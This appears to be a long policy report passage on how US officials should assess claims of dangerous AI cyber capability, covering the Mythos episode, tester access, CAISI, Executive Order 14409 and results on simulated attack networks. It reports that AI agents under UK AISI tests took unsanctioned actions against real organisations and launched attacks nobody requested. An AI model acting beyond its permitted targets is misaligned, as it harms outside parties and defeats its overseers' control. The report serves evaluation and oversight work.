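The number of articles about the statement makes it look better supported than it is. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) repeated the AP official's account, and Security Affairs and International Business Times repeated Warner's. The public evidence is therefore one senator's second-hand account and the words of one or two anonymous officials. It is well established that Warner made the remark. An authorised test probably took place and Mythos probably found flaws quickly, but no named official has confirmed either. The only public support for the claim that Mythos broke into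 almost all classified systems is Warner's own remark.

The table lists the details that would settle what the statement meant.

| Detail | What is public | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The AP official described a joint test | After an authorised test, the agencies repair the flaws. After an uninvited intrusion, they would also have to find the intruder and look for stolen data |
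| Starting access | One commenter on Hacker News said the testers were already inside the networks; another disputed it | An outside attacker would still need a way in |
| Systems | Warner said "almost all"; Straight Arrow reported that NSA tested its own classified networks; Virtual Uncle assumed that the testers used replicas | A replica may lack the monitoring and the staff that protect the real network |
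| Result | Warner said "broke into"; the AP official said "identified" flaws | Turning a flaw into a working attack can take much longer than finding it |
| Human help | Joshi believed that the testers used other tools as well | If experts did much of the work, fewer attackers could repeat it |
| Version | Reports say only "Mythos"; Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April and had a newer Mythos 5 by June | Officials need to know which model to restrict or test again |

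In June, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, but allied governments kept access to Mythos Preview, according to International Business Times. If the testers had used Preview, the order did not cover the model that worried Warner.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives answered the question about existing tools in a letter to the administration. NDTV reports that they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The signatories wanted the June order lifted, and many regularly use other AI models for security work. They therefore had relevant experience and an interest in the outcome. Even if they were right, Warner's account could still be true. In that case, several models could do similar damage, and restricting Mythos alone would give little protection.

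An official who heard the statement on 11 June could have learned most of what mattered by calling NSA and asking whether this was an authorised test and whether the testers started inside the network. If both answers were yes, the situation would not have been an emergency, but the flaws would still have needed urgent repair because other people with similar models could find them.

### Two opposite errors

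A striking demonstration can push officials into acting too soon. Suppose a company posts a video of a model taking over a server in four minutes, and the government has the model withdrawn that evening. The next day, officials learn that an engineer chose the server for the video, that it had a ten-year-old flaw, and that free tools can take it over just as fast. The withdrawal has deprived defenders of a useful model while barely hindering attackers, and the developer will be slower to contact the government next time.

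Critics of the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 saw something like this error, since the senators' letter cites a later description of the undisclosed concern as a narrow jailbreak finding. Straight Arrow reports that the order also cut off UK AISI, one of the bodies best able to test the models. Hasty repairs can also cause problems. An NSA network later went down because of work to patch flaws in the programming language PHP, according to the Director of National Intelligence and other sources in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* reported Warner saying at the time that AI was finding flaws so fast that the pressure to patch them all at once was straining systems.

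Officials can also wait too long for proof. Suppose a tester warns on Monday that a model can write working attacks after a little extra training, and the developer plans to publish its weights on Friday. The agency orders a careful comparison with older tools, which confirms the warning three weeks later, when thousands of people already have copies of the model.

Officials can avoid both errors by requiring less proof for steps that are easy to take and easy to reverse. A plausible claim is enough to justify calling the developer, asking it to keep its logs, reserving testers' time and privately warning a software company. Withdrawing a model from users requires much stronger evidence. In the second example, a request to delay publication by three weeks would have been reasonable on Monday, because the developer could publish the weights later but could not take them back once they were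 published.

### Four reports in order of urgency

The table ranks four invented reports by how soon attackers could use the capability and whether anyone could still stop them. The deadlines are judgements, not official rules, and one new fact can change the order. If the developer in the biological case planned to publish the model's weights next week, that report would move close to the top, because its worst possible outcome is the most serious of the four.

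| Rank | Report | First action | Deadline | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-weight model: an anonymous post claims that a model published two days ago can break into a common remote-access product after a day of extra training | CAISI downloads the model and tries to repeat the result; CISA privately warns the product's maker | Start within 12 hours | The evidence is weak, but attackers already have the model and nobody can recall it. CAISI can check without waiting for the developer |
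| 2 | Safeguard failure in a deployed model: a known researcher shows that one prompt makes a popular chatbot write working attack code in four attempts out of five | CAISI sends the developer the prompt and asks it to block the method and search its logs for other users | 24 hours | Anyone who learns the prompt can use it today, but the developer can limit the damage from its own servers |
| 3 | Cyber claim about an unreleased model: a developer says that its model, with safeguards off, took over a practice network in three attempts out of ten; release is four weeks away | CAISI asks for records of all ten attempts, checks how the developer protects the weights, and books testers with NSA | 3 days | The claim is credible and serious, but outsiders don't have the model. Four weeks may be barely enough for tests and repairs |
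| 4 | Biological claim resting on a written test: academics say that a deployed model beat virologists in an exam | CAISI asks the developer about any plan to publish the weights, has biologists review the questions, and gives older models the same exam | 1 day for the question about weights; 10 days for the review | The exam shows knowledge, not success in a laboratory, and older models may score as well. A poor exam would not show that the model is safe |

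## Getting access to the model and choosing who tests it

CAISI can download an open-weight model and start testing it the same day. If only the developer has the model, officials must ask for access, and how much they learn depends heavily on what the developer gives them. Several parts of the US government now want to be in charge of requesting that access.

### What testers need

Testers need the model before its release, a version with few or no safeguards, enough computing power, the developer's own results, secure facilities, and enough time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published evaluation reports and found that outside testers often get limited access and have days instead of weeks to use it.

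Testing only the commercial product has drawbacks besides its safeguards. Limits on how many requests a customer can make may keep testers from making enough attempts, and by the time testers find a danger, customers already have the model.

A developer can instead supply a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse requests. It can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Testers who have both this version and the planned public one can measure the capability and the safeguards separately. Seeing the model's written reasoning can also help them tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a lack of ability.

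Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read the answers | Little | A minor update, or a model that poses low risk |
| 2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | A substantial amount | A significant jump in capability |
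| 3 | See all the internal workings and train the model further | Nearly everything relevant | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

A capability report that might delay a release would justify the third level. The ability to train the model further matters most if someone may steal or publish the weights, since anyone who obtains them could train it too.

Computing power matters because a dangerous success may be rare. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that testers see at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

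1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, testers have about a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in 50 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. Running 300 attempts can be expensive when cyber tasks are long. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). She thought agreements with developers could help by providing more resources.

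The developer's own results show testers where to look and what the developer may have missed. Testers should still repeat some of the important tests, because a developer can choose which results to share. To do that, testers need access to the same version of the model, even after the developer has moved on to a newer one.

Secure facilities protect both the government and the developer. NSA cannot send classified test questions to an ordinary company server, and a developer may not want to copy its weights onto a government network. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, access could mean using the model on the company's servers, running it in an environment that the government controls, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Using the company's servers is likely to be the quickest to arrange, but it would rarely suit classified work.

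Developers have good reasons to be cautious about granting access. A tester with a helpful-only model could misuse it, and someone who learns how the classifiers work could leak ways to bypass them. The Congressional Research Service warns that a large store of model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of what each tester did, and supervised rooms for reading documents. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such methods could allow deeper access with less risk of leaks, but Charnock and colleagues say these methods probably need to become more efficient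 before developers can rely on them at scale.

Testers often have little time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though some outside evaluations last more than 20 working days. A week may be enough to run an existing benchmark, but if the report concerns a new kind of capability, testers may have to write new tasks and fix faults in them, and could easily run out of time before they have a trustworthy result.

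### CAISI's agreements and its troubles

CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, when the unit was still the US AI Safety Institute, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and the Commerce Department renegotiated the two older agreements to match its new priorities. Meta, which also builds advanced models, is not one of the five.

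CAISI can test the five companies' models before and after release, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which is considerable experience, but NIST counted released and unreleased models together, so the total does not show how often CAISI finished testing before the public got access.

Other agencies contribute through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Its members can take part in evaluations, and they regularly give CAISI feedback. This helps when a report needs several kinds of expertise, because CAISI can bring in a biologist or a power grid specialist without negotiating a new agreement with the developer.

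The unit has had an unstable year. In April 2026, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he started as director. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the three new agreements while they completed the executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in Hindustan Times, describes both episodes.

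The next director, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since then. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Kraprayoon and colleagues had estimated that an office that only took in reports and passed them on would cost $8 million.

In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A developer with an urgent report can still call CAISI but may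 be less sure who will decide what happens next.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The June order created a second route to unreleased models and put the security agencies in charge of it. Section 3 gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to set it up. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST. The table is based on the text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register.

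| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a), benchmark | The agencies develop and maintain a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | A developer may not learn how its model reached its score |
| (a), threshold and determination | The Director of NSA decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the defence department | NIST helps to design the process, but NSA has no duty to consult it on the determination |
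| (b)(i) | A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model | The government has no power here to examine a model if the developer does not ask |
| (b)(ii) | A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property apply | Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum |
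| (b)(iii) | The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access | The order has no criteria for choosing them |
| (c) | Nobody may read section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | The government can still use powers it has under other laws |

Clause (a) is slightly ambiguous. It assigns the agencies to set a threshold, then provides that the Director of NSA makes "such a determination". Read strictly, this phrase refers to the threshold, but commentators generally take it to cover the decision on each model as well, which would mean that the Director both sets the threshold and applies it.

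The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public release. In the earlier example, testing took 14 days and repairs took 21, for a total of 35. But repairs can continue after the partners receive the model, and they get it early mainly so that they can strengthen their defences. Officials should therefore start with the tests that might show a need to delay the partners' access.

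Under section 5, the order creates no legal rights against the government, so a developer cannot sue to enforce the order's promises. A company worried about leaks or delays would need a separate contract to protect it. The order also provides no new money, and its scheme leaves out biology. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss dangerous models if large developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short.

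Clause (c) partly reflects the limits of the President's power. As Just Security explains, the administration could lawfully have created a licensing system only under an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one passed by Congress.

Companies may still feel they have little choice. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration, which had not yet finished the voluntary framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

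"Voluntary" is legally accurate, because section 3 contains no penalty for a developer that refuses. But developers have seen the administration use other powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to its models, and may reasonably fear similar treatment.

### The framework finalised in August

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the White House has also kept the unclassified framework private.

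The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models from American companies (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). It also does little about foreign ones, since it depends on cooperation with developers. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

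The exclusion is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because a review before release is most valuable for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw afterwards. An American company that plans to publish a model's weights can still ask CAISI to test it first, but the framework gives NSA no part in that decision.

CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered which models the document covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

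There is little public evidence that developers are taking part in the voluntary tests. In late August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers about the tests. ExecutiveGov reports that he did not name any companies, say whether early access had begun, or confirm that NSA had received any unreleased model. In September, a senior US official said the policy was for American authorities to test "every new frontier model" first, which suggests that some form of review was under way by then. No agency or developer appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model.

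This secrecy causes practical problems. A critic quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most employees of AI companies lack security clearances. Many of the people who build a model therefore could not learn how a classified process works. An employee who finds a dangerous capability may not know whether it is close to the threshold, and so may see no reason to report it. The same critic says that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review instead of 30.

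### What NSPM-11 adds

On 5 June, three days after the order, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which covers the government's own use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it instructs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It also directs the defence and energy secretaries and the directors of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and research.

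The memorandum gives the security agencies a second reason to approach developers, as customers. A company that wants government contracts may be more willing to let the NSA examine its model. The memorandum also involves the Energy Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, whom section 3 of the order does not name. But it does not require any developer to hand over a model, and neither document specifies which agency should speak to a developer first.

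Buying a model does not guarantee access to it either. Parts of NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed its limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). Before restricting a model, officials should list the government testers who are using it and make sure they can continue.

### Security agencies or a civilian body

In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI defended CAISI, while David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

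AP's November report that the unit had stopped publishing its research is not quite accurate. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported halt. The halt may apply mainly to American models. One published assessment is weak evidence for that, but there would be a reason for such a policy, since anyone can test an open-weight Chinese model and the results reveal little about an American company's secrets.

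The strongest argument for having the security agencies test models is that they know things civilian testers do not. NSA collects intelligence on foreign hackers' tools and protects the networks they most want to enter, so it can judge whether a model would give those hackers anything new. It can also build tests from flaws that are too sensitive to describe in public. Developers would find it harder to train their models on secret tasks, so scores stay meaningful for longer.

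NSA also has the secure systems needed to run such tests. In May, General Rudd set up a task force across NSA and Cyber Command to work out how to run commercial models safely on their most classified networks. Much of the task force's technical expertise was to come from NSA's AI Security Center, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

A civilian body can publish its methods, and outsiders can then find its mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has a faulty practice network that no model could break into. An academic may notice the fault within days if the testers publish the task, but in a classified benchmark it could hide a dangerous capability for months. Publication also lets developers and foreign governments compare the results with their own. CAISI already has working relationships with the main companies, and its mandate covers biology and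 chemistry as well as cyber.

NSA also has a conflict of interest. Part of its job is to collect foreign intelligence, and a model that is good at finding software flaws would help with that. It might prefer to keep some of the flaws the model finds secret, or to keep a powerful model available to its own staff. No public evidence shows that this conflict has affected a test, but outsiders have no way to check.

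CAISI's independence is now also less secure. According to AP, its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear political staff could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the unit more prominence and money. A move to the White House could make decisions faster, but it would weaken one of the main arguments for a civilian tester, which is that people outside the administration can trust its results.

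The two sides disagree more about who controls the results than about the tests. CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing, so CAISI could run the unclassified part of an evaluation while NSA runs the part that requires secret knowledge. NSA has good reason to keep individual tasks secret, and probably the exact threshold. The case for keeping the framework's rules secret is much weaker, because developers need them to take part and attackers would learn little from them.

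Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* also objects to relying on a single threshold, whether public or classified. It recommends using the threshold only as a first screen, alongside checks on later training, how widely people will use the model, and whether the developer will publish the weights. These checks would help catch a model that falls just short of the threshold but reaches millions of users.

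### A proposal for independent assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the order has the Director of NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch an error. She proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

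Such centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict work for other clients, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to consult NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The extra step would take time and money. Liu considers the cost manageable because the centres already work for the defence department. Time may be the bigger problem, since an assessor who needed ten of the 30 days would leave NSA only 20 for its own tests. To save time, the centres could check the benchmark and the threshold in advance, then review individual models only when the result was close or the developer disputed it.

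The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The defence department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark was poor, particularly in a classified report that outsiders couldn't read. The proposal would still be an improvement, because a second team of experts can find technical errors even if it avoids political arguments.

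### UK AISI's access

UK AISI, which the British government created in 2023, also relies on developers' consent. It gets access through long-standing arrangements with the main companies, including an agreement with Microsoft. It has far more money than CAISI, but this has not prevented it from losing access.

In September 2026, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, the first time it had left the institute out. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

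Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* cites a senior official as saying that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article.

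Fixing the most exposed systems before more people get a powerful model makes some sense, but UK AISI has tested many of the same companies' models, and its findings would give American officials an independent check on their own results. If the British team tests after the American one, it may also have only a few days before release.

British officials who receive a report about an unreleased American model may need the agreement of both the developer and the US government to test it. If either refuses, they can ask CAISI for its results or wait to test the public version. The European Commission has more formal power, because EU law lets it demand access to a model.

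## Testing a reported cyber capability

Once testers have the model, they need to turn the report into a claim that a test could prove wrong. "It can hack companies" is too vague to settle a disagreement, because a believer could cite one success against a ten-year-old server and a sceptic could cite one failure against a bank. Developers' own thresholds can be hard to test for the same reason. According to *Path to Astra*, one way for a model to reach the Critical level that OpenAI declared for Astra is to carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets". Testers would first have to decide which targets count as hardened.

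### Turning the claim into a test plan

In one of the hypothetical reports ranked earlier, a developer says its unreleased model, with safeguards off, took over a practice network in three of ten attempts. CAISI could plan a test of that claim in six steps.

1. State the claim so that it can fail. For example: "Starting with a network connection but no password, and without human help, the model takes administrative control of an up-to-date company network that it has not seen before in at least 30% of attempts."
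2. Choose tasks that match the claim. A claim about taking over networks needs a network, and preferably two or three that the developer did not build, since one network may happen to suit the model.
3. Set the tools and the budget. Testers usually measure the budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It should be at least what the attackers in question could afford, which may be a few hundred dollars for a petty criminal and far more for a foreign intelligence service.
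4. Pick comparison models. An older model and the best public one should get the same tools, budget and number of attempts. If every model succeeds, or every model fails, the task is too easy or too hard to tell them apart.
5. Find a human baseline by timing experts on the same tasks. This shows how much skilled work the model could save an attacker. If there is no time for that, experts can estimate how long they would take, but the estimates may be well off.
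6. Write the success rule before the first attempt. With 30 attempts, for instance, nine or more takeovers would support the claim, three or fewer would refute it, and anything in between would call for more attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would manage three or fewer only about 1% of the time.

Without a rule set beforehand for what counts as success, testers can adjust the result afterwards. Suppose the model never takes over the network but twice gets within a step of doing so. A tester who is worried about the model may count these attempts as successes, while one who needs the developer's goodwill may not.

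A model can be dangerous even if tests refute the reported success rate. Three successes in 30 attempts would be strong evidence against a rate of 30%, but would still suggest that the model can take over about one in ten up-to-date networks.

The plan also has to keep the attack inside the test environment. According to UK AISI's account of a 2026 incident, it ran seven models on two practice networks, for a total of 122 runs. During these tests, some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the unsanctioned actions. OpenAI reports that UK AISI had switched on live internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks that agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet, and UK AISI considers this omission a possible cause of the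 unsanctioned actions.

Clearer instructions may not be enough to make testing safe. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that nobody had requested. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can cut off the model's internet access and give it a local copy of the tools. This is much safer, though the test may slightly understate what an attacker with a normal connection could do.

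### Four kinds of cyber test

The table compares the main kinds of test. Most reports need more than one of them.

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | What a good score shows | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzles, known as "capture the flag" | Find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in one small system | Particular skills, such as working out what a compiled program does | Whether the model can combine many steps or avoid defenders |
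| Vulnerability discovery | Search real software for flaws that nobody planted | An ability to find new flaws, which defenders want as well | Whether an attacker could reach the flaw on a live system |
| Exploit development | Build a working attack on a flaw that the testers supply | An ability to make known flaws dangerous quickly, which leaves owners less time to repair them | Whether the model could have found the flaw |
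| Simulated networks, known as "cyber ranges" | Get from a starting point to a goal across many connected computers | An ability to keep up a long attack without help | Human defenders, in most cases, and the variety of real networks |

Puzzles are easy to run and score, and testers can time people on them. But the best models now solve almost all of them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that sceptics of Anthropic's claims argued that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Similar scores are weak evidence of similar capability if both models are close to a perfect score.

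UK AISI also uses puzzles to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since far exceeded that trend. Officials can use the trend to guess how soon a rival model will catch up, but the figures for the newest models are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so they were too easy to show its limit.

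Models have more room to improve on discovery tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a benchmark that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite".

A model's failure to find flaws in a discovery test is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many the software contains. Astra found and exploited several flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used software. Testers who find flaws like these need to tell the software's makers privately, so they should arrange how to do that before the test begins.

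Exploit-development benchmarks test a stage between discovering a flaw and carrying out a full attack. CAISI and UK AISI used one called ExploitBench when they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It gives the model a flaw and measures whether the model can develop a complete, working exploit for it.

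UK AISI began with puzzles adapted from public competitions but moved towards building its own networks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use.

### UK AISI's 32-step range

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Nobody measured this time, so it gives only a rough idea of how much work a model saves.

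*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which a model tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database through a 32-step attack. The model runs in an ordinary agent program that lets it reason, issue a command, read the result and reason again. It has standard security-testing tools and can use up to 100 million tokens. The program condenses earlier work so that a long attack fits in the model's memory. Scorers group the steps into nine milestones and record how far each attempt gets, so unfinished attacks still provide information.

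In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a site with industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Officials who read only that it failed might wrongly conclude that power stations and water plants are safe from it.

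Anthropic then gave UK AISI a version of the same model saved later in its development. In results published in May, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 reported earlier that month in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Officials comparing results should therefore check the exact version and the date as well as the model's name.

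The range was much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It had no active defenders and lacked protective software that real networks often have. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

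Testers can learn a little more from such a range by counting the actions that would have triggered an alarm. If the model takes 40 such actions before it reaches the database, a company with staff watching the network would have a good chance of stopping it, although many small organisations have nobody watching at night.

### The harder range of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from a tougher range called Zero Energy. The range represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate areas for office work, management and research. UK AISI did not plant any route through it. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model's task was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers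 in the research area.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

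A wrongly configured router made the task easier than UK AISI had intended, because it let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer computers. The result therefore shows what the models can do inside a network but gives little information about whether they could have got in. UK AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

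Zero Energy ran automatic protection software but had no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack. UK AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches issued from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Some of these differences could make a real network harder to attack, but the disorder of a large company might make its network easier to attack.

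Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Officials should therefore treat the result as a serious warning for ordinary companies and as weaker evidence about the best-defended ones.

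### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate well below or above 30%, such as 15% or 50%, because luck can strongly affect the result of so few attempts. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

For *k* successes in *n* attempts, the exact version of the interval runs from *p*₁ to *p*₂, where:

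- at the rate *p*₁, the chance of *k* or more successes is 2.5%
- at the rate *p*₂, the chance of *k* or fewer successes is 2.5%

If every attempt succeeds, the top of the interval is 100%, and if every attempt fails, the bottom is zero. The table gives the intervals for the range results.

| Model | Range | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
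| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, May count | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The two Mythos versions' results on The Last Ones do not by themselves establish that the newer version had improved. If the versions were equally capable and finished nine of their 20 combined attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more completions about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the April version had never done, and this is separate evidence that it probably had improved.

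Testers need 40 to 50 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 50 attempts would cost about $8,400, which CAISI could afford.

Time is the tighter limit. Thirty runs at GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours would take 53 days if testers did them one after another, but Executive Order 14409 provides for at most 30 days of early access. Testers therefore need several copies of the network so they can do multiple runs at once.

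The difference on Zero Energy is too large for luck to explain. If the two models were equally capable, the chance that GPT-5.6 Sol would have all the failures and GPT-6.2 Astra all 12 successes would be about 1 in 6,000, even if Sol had made only five attempts.

Failures need more attempts than people often expect. If a model fails all *n* attempts, the top of the interval is the rate *p* for which:

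(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025

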